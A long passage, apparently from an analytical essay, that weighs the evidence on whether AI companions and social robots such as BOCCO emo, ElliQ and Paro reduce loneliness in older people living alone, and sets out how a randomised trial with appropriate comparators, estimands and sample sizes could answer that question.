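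### Human operators behind a robot in Tokyo

Murayama and Takase studied older people who don't have staff and neighbours down the corridor, as care home residents do. They recruited 73 people in and around Tokyo who were at least 65, lived alone and scored as lonely on a three-question version of the UCLA scale. They randomly assigned 36 to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot. The other 37 got nothing during those weeks but could have the robot afterwards, as on a waitlist. In each group, 34 people finished. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

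| Group | Loneliness before | Loneliness after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| No robot | 39.3 | 38.9 |

Murayama and Takase estimate that loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot than without it (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). That is about 0.28 standard deviations, very close to the average effect of befriending and other social support. Well-being improved by 1.9 points more with the robot, on a scale from 0 to 25. There was no clear difference in depression, self-rated health or how often people laughed.

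The robot group started 1.9 points lonelier, so regression to the mean would have lowered its scores slightly more than the other group's. Assuming the correlation of 0.73 used earlier, this accounts for about half a point, and most of the effect remains.

The robot's replies, however, came from people. When a user spoke to BOCCO emo about her day or her worries, the robot sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts and answered at any hour, though users didn't always get the same one. Users averaged 5.5 of these exchanges a day.

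The BOCCO trial compared human contact through a robot with no service. Because a person wrote the messages, the trial is closer to a test of a telephone helpline than of ChatGPT. One 90-year-old woman wrote that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but she correctly observed that BOCCO "was similar to interpersonal communication".

Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to automated robots too, because people who use those describe similar experiences. This is weak support, since a lonely man might describe both his daughter's calls and his radio as company even if they don't relieve his loneliness equally. An AI might well write replies as good as the operators', but the trial didn't test one, and some users valued knowing that a person had written the words.

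The robot also sent greetings and quizzes every morning and evening, and reminded people to eat, take their medicine and keep appointments. Relatives could type messages on their phones for it to read aloud, and an 89-year-old woman said she was happy to talk to her daughter and grandchildren through it. The 3.1 points are the combined effect of the operators, the relatives, the quizzes, the reminders and having a small talking object in the room. That total is enough for an agency thinking of buying the same service, but anyone who wants to know what an AI companion would do needs to know how much of the effect would remain without the operators.

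The participants were also less isolated than living alone might suggest. They saw or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives about 37 times a month, more than once a day. Their average loneliness score was about 40, similar to that of the Shiraz students and well below the widow's 55. Researchers can easily check whether someone lives alone when recruiting, but that doesn't establish that the person is isolated.

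Counting those contacts also let the researchers check whether the robot displaced human contact. Contact hardly changed in either group, and the estimated effect of the robot was an extra 0.1 contacts a month. But the margin of error runs from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more, so the robot could have reduced people's contact by a fifth without the trial detecting it. Four weeks may also be too short for people to lose touch with friends.

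### New York's "95% reduction"

A much more famous number comes from New York State, whose ageing agency gives ElliQ to older people. WAMC (2023), a public radio station, reported that the agency's acting director, Greg Olsen, said the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. The same month, Fortune attributed a different claim to him, that 95% of users reported a reduction. The stronger claim still appears in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026), which describes ElliQ as "reducing loneliness by 95%".

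The two claims describe very different effects. The widow scores 55 without a companion, 35 points above the bottom of the UCLA scale. A 95% reduction would take her down to about 22 and make her one of the least lonely people ever measured. But if 95 out of 100 users each became one point less lonely, 95% of users would have experienced a reduction, and the average score would fall by less than a point.

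The evidence supports only the weaker claim, and not very well. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. The team used a short questionnaire about the effects of companion robots because they considered the alternatives too complex. Of the 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those agreed or strongly agreed that the robot's company made them less lonely.

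Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, reported a higher figure from what appears to be the same survey. Its *The Results Are In* (2023) also gives 173 replies from 278 users, but reports that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents", probably because it counts weaker answers. When Broadbent and colleagues include people who said their quality of life was only "somewhat better", the share reporting an improvement rises from 74% to 90%. New York's 95% comes from 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also among the 173.

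To answer a question like this, users have to work out their own counterfactual. A woman who may have had ElliQ for nine months has to imagine her evenings without it and decide whether she would feel lonelier. If she compares her life now with the terrible week before the robot arrived, she will credit it with any recovery that would have happened anyway. She could also truthfully give the same answer about a cat or a radio.

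The people who answered were probably among the most satisfied:

- Staff in at least one New York county assessed whether people were a good match for ElliQ before giving them one.
- The survey covered only people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, which leaves out anyone who sent it back in the first month.
- Those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who didn't.
- ElliQ itself presented the questions, which may have made it awkward to answer that it was no help.

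Among survey respondents, 80% felt less lonely. At worst, if nobody who ignored the survey felt less lonely, that is 50% of the users approached. But even if every user had felt less lonely, the size of the robot's effect would be unknown, because there was no comparison group to show how people's loneliness would have changed without the robot.

The study had no controls, although Intuition Robotics calls the people surveyed a "randomized group of users" and Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls". The company may have chosen at random whom to survey, but that is different from choosing at random who gets a robot. Broadbent told Demaitre that the company had primarily run the study itself. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Broadbent said the next step should be a randomised trial in which half of the participants get ElliQ and half get "something else".

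Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials in their paper but don't mention one that had already finished. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the trial's registry entry. Allison Sekuler, the neuroscientist who recommends AI as a supplement to human company, led the trial. People who lived alone were to get ElliQ for eight weeks, either immediately or after an eight-week wait, and fill in the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at each stage. This is very nearly the trial the widow's daughter needs. It ran from March 2019 to July 2020 and enrolled 54 of a planned 100 people, but the entry gives no results.

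Even with results, the trial might be inconclusive. With 27 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the trial could easily fail to detect a 3-point gain like the widow's. The pandemic also began during the trial, and a lockdown could have made any talking device seem more valuable than it would in an ordinary spring.

In January 2024, Intuition Robotics announced that it had added generative AI, the kind of technology behind ChatGPT, to ElliQ. The 2023 figures therefore describe an earlier version, which may have been worse at conversation than the current one.

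### Voice assistants and bundled help

Voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo cost far less than most robots, but few studies of them have had a comparison group. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash include three American studies that gave the devices to 15, 16 and 34 people in their own homes or in independent living facilities, and none of the three had a control group.

In one study that Satake and colleagues describe, people who were lonelier at the start were more likely to greet their voice assistant as they would a person, and those who greeted it became less lonely over time. This doesn't show that treating a device as company makes it work better, because the loneliest people would be expected to improve most anyway through regression to the mean.

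A larger study followed 291 older people who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that frequent users had become less lonely two months later. The study didn't assign how often people used the speaker, so feeling better could have led them to use it more. A man recovering from a bad winter, for example, may start to play music, ask about the weather and ring his brother in the same month.

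Another study used a voice assistant in both groups. It recruited 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain, and for 12 weeks everyone talked to the assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with an enhanced version of the routine. The result can help in choosing between the two routines, but it can't show whether either is better than having no voice assistant.

Most of these devices also do much more than keep people company. The machines in the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed offered riddles, singing, dancing, video calls, dietary advice, cognitive training or help with online shopping. Fortune reports that ElliQ's users in New York averaged 33.6 interactions a day, and that Olsen credited its activities around medication, hydration, nutrition and mindfulness. In the survey, 56% of users said it helped them connect with other people.

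Robots that combine small talk with reminders and video calls may be excellent products. A reminder that prevents a missed pill is useful whether or not the person feels befriended, and a video call with a grandson may relieve loneliness better than any conversation with a machine. But to isolate the effect of companionship, researchers would have to give the comparison group the same device without the small talk.

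The same problem affects a study of PIO, a robot parrot. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, reports that people who used the parrot ended up with significantly different loneliness scores from a control group. But the parrot was part of a cognitive exercise programme, so the exercises may also have contributed to the difference. Satake and colleagues add that the programme's participants were notably well educated, which may have affected their results.

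### Three pooled estimates

Three recent reviews combine many of these studies, but they pooled different comparisons, so their similar-looking averages don't necessarily support each other. Satake and colleagues averaged only the change in people who used a robot or another conversational agent. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash mixed such changes with comparisons against control groups. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, accepted only randomised trials.

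| Review | Studies | Comparison | Reduction in loneliness (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satake and colleagues | 10 | Before and after | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, all studies | 19 | Mixed | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| The same review, without control groups | 11 | Before and after | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| The same review, with control groups | 8 | Robot against control group | 0.88 | about 0.05 to 1.71 |
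| Gou and colleagues | 3 | Randomised trials only | 0.67 | −1.23 to 2.57 |

The estimate of 0.35 has the narrowest interval but is the weakest evidence of cause and effect, since regression to the mean alone could produce a change of that size. Satake and colleagues urge caution and note that the few controlled trials found only small differences between groups. Robots seemed to do better than other agents (0.48 against 0.27), but that comparison included only four robot studies.

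For the controlled studies in the second review, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report an average effect of −0.878, where negative numbers mean less loneliness, with an interval from −1.71 to 0.042. That interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with their p-value of 0.042. The lower limit is 0.83 below the estimate, so the upper limit should be 0.83 above it, at about −0.05. The printed upper limit seems to be missing its minus sign, so the average is statistically significant, but only just.

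Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that the controlled studies found larger effects than the uncontrolled ones because more rigorous studies are better at capturing what robots do. But a control group normally lets researchers subtract improvement that would have happened anyway, so there is no general reason for it to increase the effect. The two sets of studies also involved different people. Seven of the eight controlled studies took place in nursing homes, dementia care centres or a hospital, while most of the studies in people's own homes had no control group. The review also concludes that robots help more in institutions, but it can't easily separate the effect of the setting from that of the study design.

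One study may have raised the average a lot. It gave 18 hospital patients in Turkey a robotic cat and compared them with 18 others. Its effect was 1.9 standard deviations larger than the average effect in people's own homes. That difference would be about 20 points on the UCLA scale, which is implausibly large for a toy cat.

The review's average may also include differences between groups from before anyone had a robot, since the key to its chart of results lists "pre-intervention" among the time points with effect sizes. If so, the average partly measures how the groups happened to differ at the start. This might explain why the New Zealand trial of Paro counts as one of the weaker results in the review, despite its 7-point gap.

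Results also vary across the controlled studies far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash estimate, about one robot programme in five would leave people lonelier than the control group.

Unpublished studies are another concern. The reviewers found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing, but suggested that the pattern might be natural, because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. This doesn't explain the pattern. Even if a robot reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations, chance would make it appear harmful in more than a fifth of trials with 13 people per group, so some of those results should have turned up. Satake and colleagues found no clear sign of missing studies in their smaller set.

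The three trials that Gou and colleagues pooled had the best designs but very little data, with 95 people in the AI groups and 95 in the control groups. With the Shiraz standard deviation, the pooled interval runs from 28 points less lonely to 13 points lonelier. It is wide partly because three trials give a very poor estimate of how much results vary, so the method multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval would include zero even with the usual multiplier.

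The three trials also answer different questions:

- One gave people with mild dementia in Taiwan half an hour a week with Paro in a group, for six weeks.
- One was the study of people with chronic pain, in which both groups used a voice assistant.
- One placed Pepper, a humanoid robot, with care home residents for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

The Pepper trial had two comparison groups, one with a more limited version of the robot's software and one with ordinary care. Judging by the ages they list, the two later reviews each used a different comparison group. An average over these trials doesn't estimate a companion's effect relative to any particular alternative, so adding more trials with the same mixture of comparators wouldn't solve this problem.

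Gou and colleagues found clearer results for depression, with an average reduction of 0.25 standard deviations across seven trials. Most of that reduction seems to come from cognitive exercise programmes, which reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. Programmes designed for companionship reduced it by only 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

### Staff attention, proxy ratings and novelty

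Many robot sessions need a carer to fetch the robot, gather the residents and help those who can't hold it. If residents in the control group stay in their rooms, the trial compares a robot plus a carer's attention with neither. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving residents alone with the robot, as Moyle's team did, or by giving the control group the same time with a carer. Only the second approach shows whether the carer would have done as well without a robot.

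The results can also depend on who rates them. Someone with severe dementia may be unable to report how lonely she is, so researchers often measure mood or agitation instead. Two of the trials that Gou and colleagues reviewed used the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, which relies partly on a carer's report. A carer who has watched a resident smile at Paro every morning knows which group the resident is in, and may rate her as happier than she is.

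In the Australian trial, video recordings showed less agitation with Paro than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire about agitated behaviour showed no difference between the groups. Perhaps the seal calmed people while they held it and the effect then wore off, as relief from a chatbot seems to do. The questionnaire may also have missed small changes.

Companies that provide the robots have often been involved in evaluating them as well. In Tokyo, staff from SECOM, one of the firms that provided the robot service, delivered the questionnaires when they set up and collected the robots. Participants filled them in alone, and the researchers asked them to be honest, but an 82-year-old may not want to disappoint the person who installed her robot. One of the planners of the Grace trial worked for the company behind the robot.

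Novelty could inflate the results further. The trials that Gou and colleagues reviewed lasted two to 12 weeks, and a talking robot gives people something to talk about in its first month. One woman in the Tokyo trial introduced hers to her friends. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no sign that longer programmes worked worse, but the studies whose length they list ran for at most 12 weeks, too short to show what happens after a year, when the robot is no longer new. The ElliQ users surveyed had kept theirs for over nine months on average, which suggests that some people stay interested, but the survey left out those who gave up early.

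Few studies have measured isolation as well as loneliness. Zhang and Qin describe one that did, which followed 60 older people who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. After two months, the robot group had improved more than the control group on social isolation, loneliness and depression. If people with the robot really did see more of others, it had an effect that the Tokyo robot apparently did not. By contrast, in an eight-week study of 110 people living alone, those who felt more strongly that a chatbot was a social presence were not clearly less isolated.

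Paro and AIBO don't hold conversations, and few of the other machines in these studies used a language model. Newer systems could do much better, but fluent speech may not be enough. When researchers refined a companion robot running on GPT-4o, it replied faster and people found its conversation more natural, but their ratings of its companionship changed little.

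## Matching the comparison to the decision, and a trial that would test it

Researchers have compared AI companions with silence, YouTube, word games, bus trips, a switched-off robot seal and a fellow student. Each comparator suits a different question, so none is right for every evaluation. An expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health formed to deal with disputes about comparators agreed unanimously that a comparator should above all suit the trial's main purpose (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*).

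The panel thought many trials are designed to answer one of three questions. To find out whether a treatment works at all, researchers should compare it with no treatment or a waitlist. To find out how well it works against a real alternative, they need to compare it with a service people could actually get. To find out why it works, they need a close match that lacks the treatment's supposed active ingredient, such as the switched-off seal. A comparator that suits one question is unlikely to suit the others.

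Freedland and colleagues suspect that arguments about comparators are often disagreements about what the trial is for. A reviewer who complains that a companion trial "didn't control for attention" wants to know why companions work. The widow's daughter may not care whether the conversation or the attention made her mother feel better.

One worry is that this view lets developers choose whichever question suits their product. The panel's report quotes a partial safeguard from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, which discourages comparisons with usual care or nothing unless those are genuine options. Carrying on alone is a genuine option for a widow with no visitors, but sitting in silence, as one of De Freitas's groups did, is a genuine option for hardly anyone.

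### Who is deciding

| Who decides | Their question | The comparison that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated person or her family | Would she be less lonely with a companion than if life went on as it is? | A companion against her ordinary life, including the radio, the neighbours and any AI she already uses |
| A clinician | Should I suggest a companion to this patient, or refer her to something else? | A companion against therapy, a befriending scheme or a group that has places now |
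| A public funder | What would reduce loneliness most for this budget? | A companion against the best help that the same money could deliver |
| A regulator | What would happen to users if we restricted the product? | Access against restricted access, for everyone who uses it, including what they would switch to |
| A developer | Is the new version better for users than the old one, and does either help? | The new version against the old one, and both against no companion |

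The table omits a close friend nearby because none of these people can supply one. The standard of a good friendship still affects what researchers should measure. If human company matters for more than its effect on loneliness scores, researchers should measure how much of it people have.

The clinician could also do both, since a companion doesn't use up a place in group therapy. She would then want to compare a referral plus a companion with the referral alone.

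A sound trial can fail to answer a funder's question if it uses the wrong comparator. *Early technology review* describes an advisory panel that told a company to change its planned comparator to one closer to current practice. Otherwise, the trial's results would have been irrelevant to health professionals and payers.

Funders also have to count what they save when one service replaces another. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) studied Head Start, the American public preschool programme for disadvantaged children. About a third of its pupils came from competing preschools, many of which also received public money. After accounting for the public money saved, the study estimated that Head Start's benefits were well above its costs under a wide range of assumptions. Similarly, if an AI companion replaces visits that a council pays for, the council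 should subtract the benefit of those visits from the companion's benefit, and the price of the visits from the companion's cost.

### Writing the question down

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises rules for testing medicines, introduces a way to make such questions exact. An estimand is a precise description of the effect that researchers want to estimate. The daughter's might be:

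- Population: lonely people over 75 who live alone and have few social ties
- Treatment: an AI companion, with help setting it up
- Comparator: ordinary life, with whatever services and technology they already use
- Outcome: the average score on the 20-item UCLA scale
- Time: twelve months after the start
- People who stop using the companion: include their scores anyway

The last line can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 widows get an AI companion and 40 stop using it after a month.

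| | Average score without a companion | Average score after being given one |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 who keep using it | 53 | 50 |
| The 40 who give up | 57 | 57 |
| All 100 | 54.6 | 52.8 |

Giving these women a companion lowers their average score by 1.8 points. An agency that has to pay for all 100 devices needs this figure. A daughter who is sure her mother would keep using it should care more about the 3-point drop among the 60.

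A company might instead compare its 60 continuing users, at 50, with a usual-care group of similar widows, at 54.6, and announce a gain of 4.6 points. No group in the table gained that much. The women who kept using the companion were less lonely to begin with, while the usual-care group includes women who would have stopped using one. ICH warns against this kind of comparison. The 3-point figure is much harder to estimate than the 1.8, because researchers can't see which women in the usual-care group would have kept using a companion.

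Researchers should also record why people stop using the device, since one woman may stop because she has joined a choir and another because the device upset her. They should keep sending questionnaires to both. ICH distinguishes stopping a treatment, which also happens in ordinary life, from leaving the study, which results in missing data.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking a finished trial's claims by stating the result in one sentence that names the people, the AI, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the outcome, the alternative and the period. The Tokyo trial's result can be stated this way: among lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone, a robot with human operators lowered loneliness by 3.1 points (0.4 to 5.9) over four weeks compared with no robot. New York's 95% figure can't, because it has no identifiable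 comparison.

### The averaging problem

Even a well-specified estimand can combine people whose alternatives are very different. The average gain is then:

average gain = sum over alternatives of (share of people facing the alternative × their average gain compared with it)

Suppose that without a companion 60% of the people in a trial would be alone and 40% would see friends. The companion makes the first group 3 points less lonely, and it makes the second group 4 points lonelier because they stay at home with it.

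0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.2

The trial would report a gain of 0.2 points, which describes nobody in it. Recruiting more people would only make the 0.2 more precise.

The average also depends on where the researchers recruit, so two excellent trials of the same product could reach opposite conclusions. The companion shows an average gain of 1.6 points if 80% of participants would otherwise be alone, but a loss of 0.5 points if only half would be.

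If a charity serving 100 such people gave all of them a companion, the total gain would be 20 points. If it could identify the 60 who would otherwise be alone and give companions only to them, the total would be 180. A regulator who can only allow or ban the product has to use the average effect, and should weight it to reflect the people who actually use the product, who may be far more sociable than the charity's clients.

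### The trial, step by step

The trial the daughter needs would start by recruiting people who are both lonely and isolated. Researchers could require a UCLA score of at least 50 and a score below 12 on the short Lubben scale. The UCLA scale has no agreed cut-off, so 50 is only a convenient line, the bottom of the "moderately high" band in *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*. Online panels would miss many of these people, and recruiting through doctors, meal deliveries and home-care agencies would reach more of them.

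Before anyone knows which group they are in, participants would keep a diary for two weeks, recording, for example, who phones them and whom they phone. They would also say what they expect to do over the next year without an AI companion, including whether they plan to join anything. Researchers could then estimate the effect separately for people with different alternatives. People are bad at predicting their own futures, but the usual-care group's diaries would later show how far off their predictions were.

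The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups.

| Group | What people get | What comparing it with the companion group shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | A talking companion and help setting it up | |
| Usual care | Their ordinary lives and existing services | Whether the companion helps compared with the isolation they face |
| Human calls | A weekly half-hour call from the same trained person | Whether the companion does as well as organised human help |
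| Active control | The same device with radio, quizzes and reminders, but no conversation | Whether the companionship adds anything to the device |

Freedland and colleagues would probably object to this many groups, because their panel prefers a trial that answers one question well. They warn that even three-group trials cost more, enroll more people and can produce results that are hard to interpret. For instance, the companion might do clearly better than usual care while the active control falls in between, not clearly different from either.

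The researchers can partly answer this objection by naming the comparison with usual care as the main one in advance. If money runs short, they should drop the active control first. That control helps to explain an effect, but few families are choosing between a talking device and a deliberately silenced one. People may also lose interest in the silenced device. In a depression trial the panel describes, 87% of patients completed at least 12 of 16 therapy sessions, but only 73% completed that many comparator sessions. The word games Guingrich and Graziano used might hold people's attention better, but they differ from a companion in too many ways to isolate the effect of conversation.

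People in the usual-care group should be free to join a lunch club, see a therapist or download ChatGPT. Freedland, Mohr and colleagues write in *Usual and unusual care* that help from outside a study has important but under-recognised effects on it. The AI guidelines treat unsanctioned AI use in a control group as contamination, which it would be if the trial were comparing AI with no AI. But the daughter wants to know about ordinary life, which increasingly includes AI, so researchers should record this use without restricting it.

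Updates to the companion are harder to handle. Fixing the model version, as the guidelines suggest, gives everyone the same treatment throughout, but a version fixed for a year would be out of date, and real users get updates whether they want them or not. One compromise is to fix the version for the first three months, then allow ordinary updates and log their dates.

At three, six and twelve months, an interviewer who doesn't know which group each participant is in would go through the UCLA scale with them, at a time unrelated to their last chat. The researchers would also count human contact, using phone records (with permission) and a one-week diary. They should count the calls participants make separately from those they receive, and leave out the study's own weekly calls, which would otherwise inflate the human-calls group's total.

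After a year, the researchers would ask who in the companion group was willing to risk losing the companion for three months, then randomly choose half of those volunteers to go without it. ICH lists this design, randomised withdrawal, among those that some questions need. Unlike the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, this trial would have loneliness scores from before participants began using AI. Interviews after two weeks and again after three months would help to distinguish missing a companion from losing its benefits. As in the ChatGPT experiment, the most attached users would probably refuse to take part.

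### How many people it needs

A formula from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rough answer:

n ≈ 16/d² people per group

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The formula gives the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size at the usual 5% significance cut-off. An effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires 400. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For a 90% chance, the 16 in the formula becomes 21.

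The AI guidelines recommend a much stricter cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the 16 to about 27. The Flourish result has a p-value of 0.04, so it would fall well short of that cut-off.

Suppose loneliness scores in the trial have a standard deviation of 8, about the same as in the control groups that Masi and colleagues used. Detecting a 2-point effect (0.25 standard deviations) at the usual cut-off would take 256 people in each of the four groups, or 1,024 in all. If about 3% of the people contacted enquired, as in the befriending trial by Mountain and colleagues, researchers would have to contact about 33,000 people to get 1,024 enquiries, and many who enquired wouldn't qualify.

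The calls would take 128 hours a week. Given Mountain's difficulty finding volunteers, the researchers would be wise to pay about four full-time staff.

Adjusting for people's scores at the start would roughly halve the number of people needed if those scores correlate at 0.7 with scores a year later. The correlation is usually weaker among people selected for being lonely, though, and in a sample this old some participants will die or move into care during the year. It would be safer to recruit the full number and treat any saving as a reserve.

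### "As good as" human calls

If the companion is cheaper than human calls and available immediately, a charity may only need it to work nearly as well. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment can be and still be acceptable. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin.

Suppose calls would lower loneliness by 4 points compared with usual care, and the charity would accept a companion up to 2 points worse than the calls. The companion passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that margin, as EMA's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires for medicines in Europe. With 256 people per group, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the estimated difference.

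| Companion group compared with calls group | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points lonelier | 1.1 less lonely to 1.7 lonelier | Passes |
| 1 point lonelier | 0.4 less lonely to 2.4 lonelier | Fails |

The second difference isn't statistically significant, but the companion still fails because it could be 2.4 points worse. A nonsignificant difference therefore doesn't show that two things are equally good. The chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues called "on par" with a stranger would pass only with a margin of about 7 points out of 100, which is as large as the fall in loneliness after talking to the stranger.

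Choosing the margin is a matter of judgement. EMA asks for both clinical and statistical reasons and says that no rule covers every situation. It consulted until May 2026 on a draft replacement for this guidance. In a conference talk, Patrick Phillips called the margin "essentially arbitrary" and objected that patients want treatments that are superior, not slightly worse. The charity and the widow may well disagree about what 2 points of loneliness are worth, because she would be the one left lonelier while the charity saved money.

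*Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, a study of online therapy, counts a fall of just under 3 points on a nine-question UCLA scale as a reliable improvement. That threshold is how far one person's score must move before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. It can't serve as the trial's margin, which depends on how much extra loneliness people would accept in exchange for a cheaper service.

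A companion can also match human calls without being effective. In Mountain's trial, most of the befriending calls were never made, so even a useless device might have done as well. This is the best argument for including both usual care and human calls in the same trial, despite the panel's warning. If the calls group ends up no less lonely than the usual-care group, matching it means little. A similar problem arises when many people in both the companion and calls groups stop their treatment, because the groups' results will then look alike however different the treatments were.

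### The ethics of withholding help

Half of the people in this trial would get neither a companion nor a weekly call for a year, although they are lonely. Withholding the companion is fairly easy to defend, because no trial has shown that having one reduces lasting loneliness among isolated people compared with their ordinary lives. The companion group could even end up worse off than the usual-care group if its members lose touch with people. The researchers should check the contact counts during the year and be ready to stop the trial.

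Withholding human calls is harder to justify, because befriending probably helps a little. If a town already phones its isolated residents, researchers shouldn't take those calls away from anyone. They could keep the calls for every group, but they would then be testing what an AI companion adds to calls. If there are only enough callers for a quarter of the people who want calls, a lottery is as fair as any other way to choose who gets them.

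Freedland and colleagues note that some communities may still think it unjust to give some members free help and others none. The researchers could promise the usual-care group a companion at the end, but this would put that group on a waitlist. The panel cites trials for depression and social anxiety in which people on waitlists improved less than people who got no treatment. A year is also a long wait for someone aged 85. The panel is particularly concerned about trials that discourage people in the comparison group from getting help elsewhere. It would be better to give everyone the same list of local services at the start, and to immediately refer anyone who seems severely depressed or suicidal, whichever group they are in.

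### When nobody can withhold access

Researchers can't keep people away from a chatbot that is free on every phone, but they can randomise encouragement to use one. Suppose they take 1,000 isolated people and send a helper to half of them to set up a companion and show them how to use it. A year later, 50% of the encouraged group use one regularly, compared with 10% of the others, and the encouraged group is on average 1.2 points less lonely.

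The visits changed the behaviour of only 40% of people, so those people must account for the whole difference:

1.2 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 3 points

Kline and Walters separate the effect of offering a programme from the effect of taking part compared with participants' next best alternative. Here the offer has an effect of 1.2 points, and taking part has an effect of 3 points. The effect compared with having nothing at all would differ from both, because some of these people would otherwise have gone to a lunch club.

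The calculation assumes that the visit affects loneliness only by getting people to use the companion, and that it doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used one. The first assumption is doubtful because an hour with a friendly visitor could itself reduce loneliness. The other half should therefore get a visit of the same length, perhaps to help with their phone settings.

An encouragement design also needs about six times as many participants as an ordinary trial to reach the same precision when only 40% of people respond to encouragement. With 500 people in each half and the same spread of scores as before, the margin of error is about 1 point for the 1.2-point difference and about 2.5 points for the 3-point estimate. The estimate also leaves out the 10% who would have found a companion without any help, who may include the people who talk to one for four hours a night.
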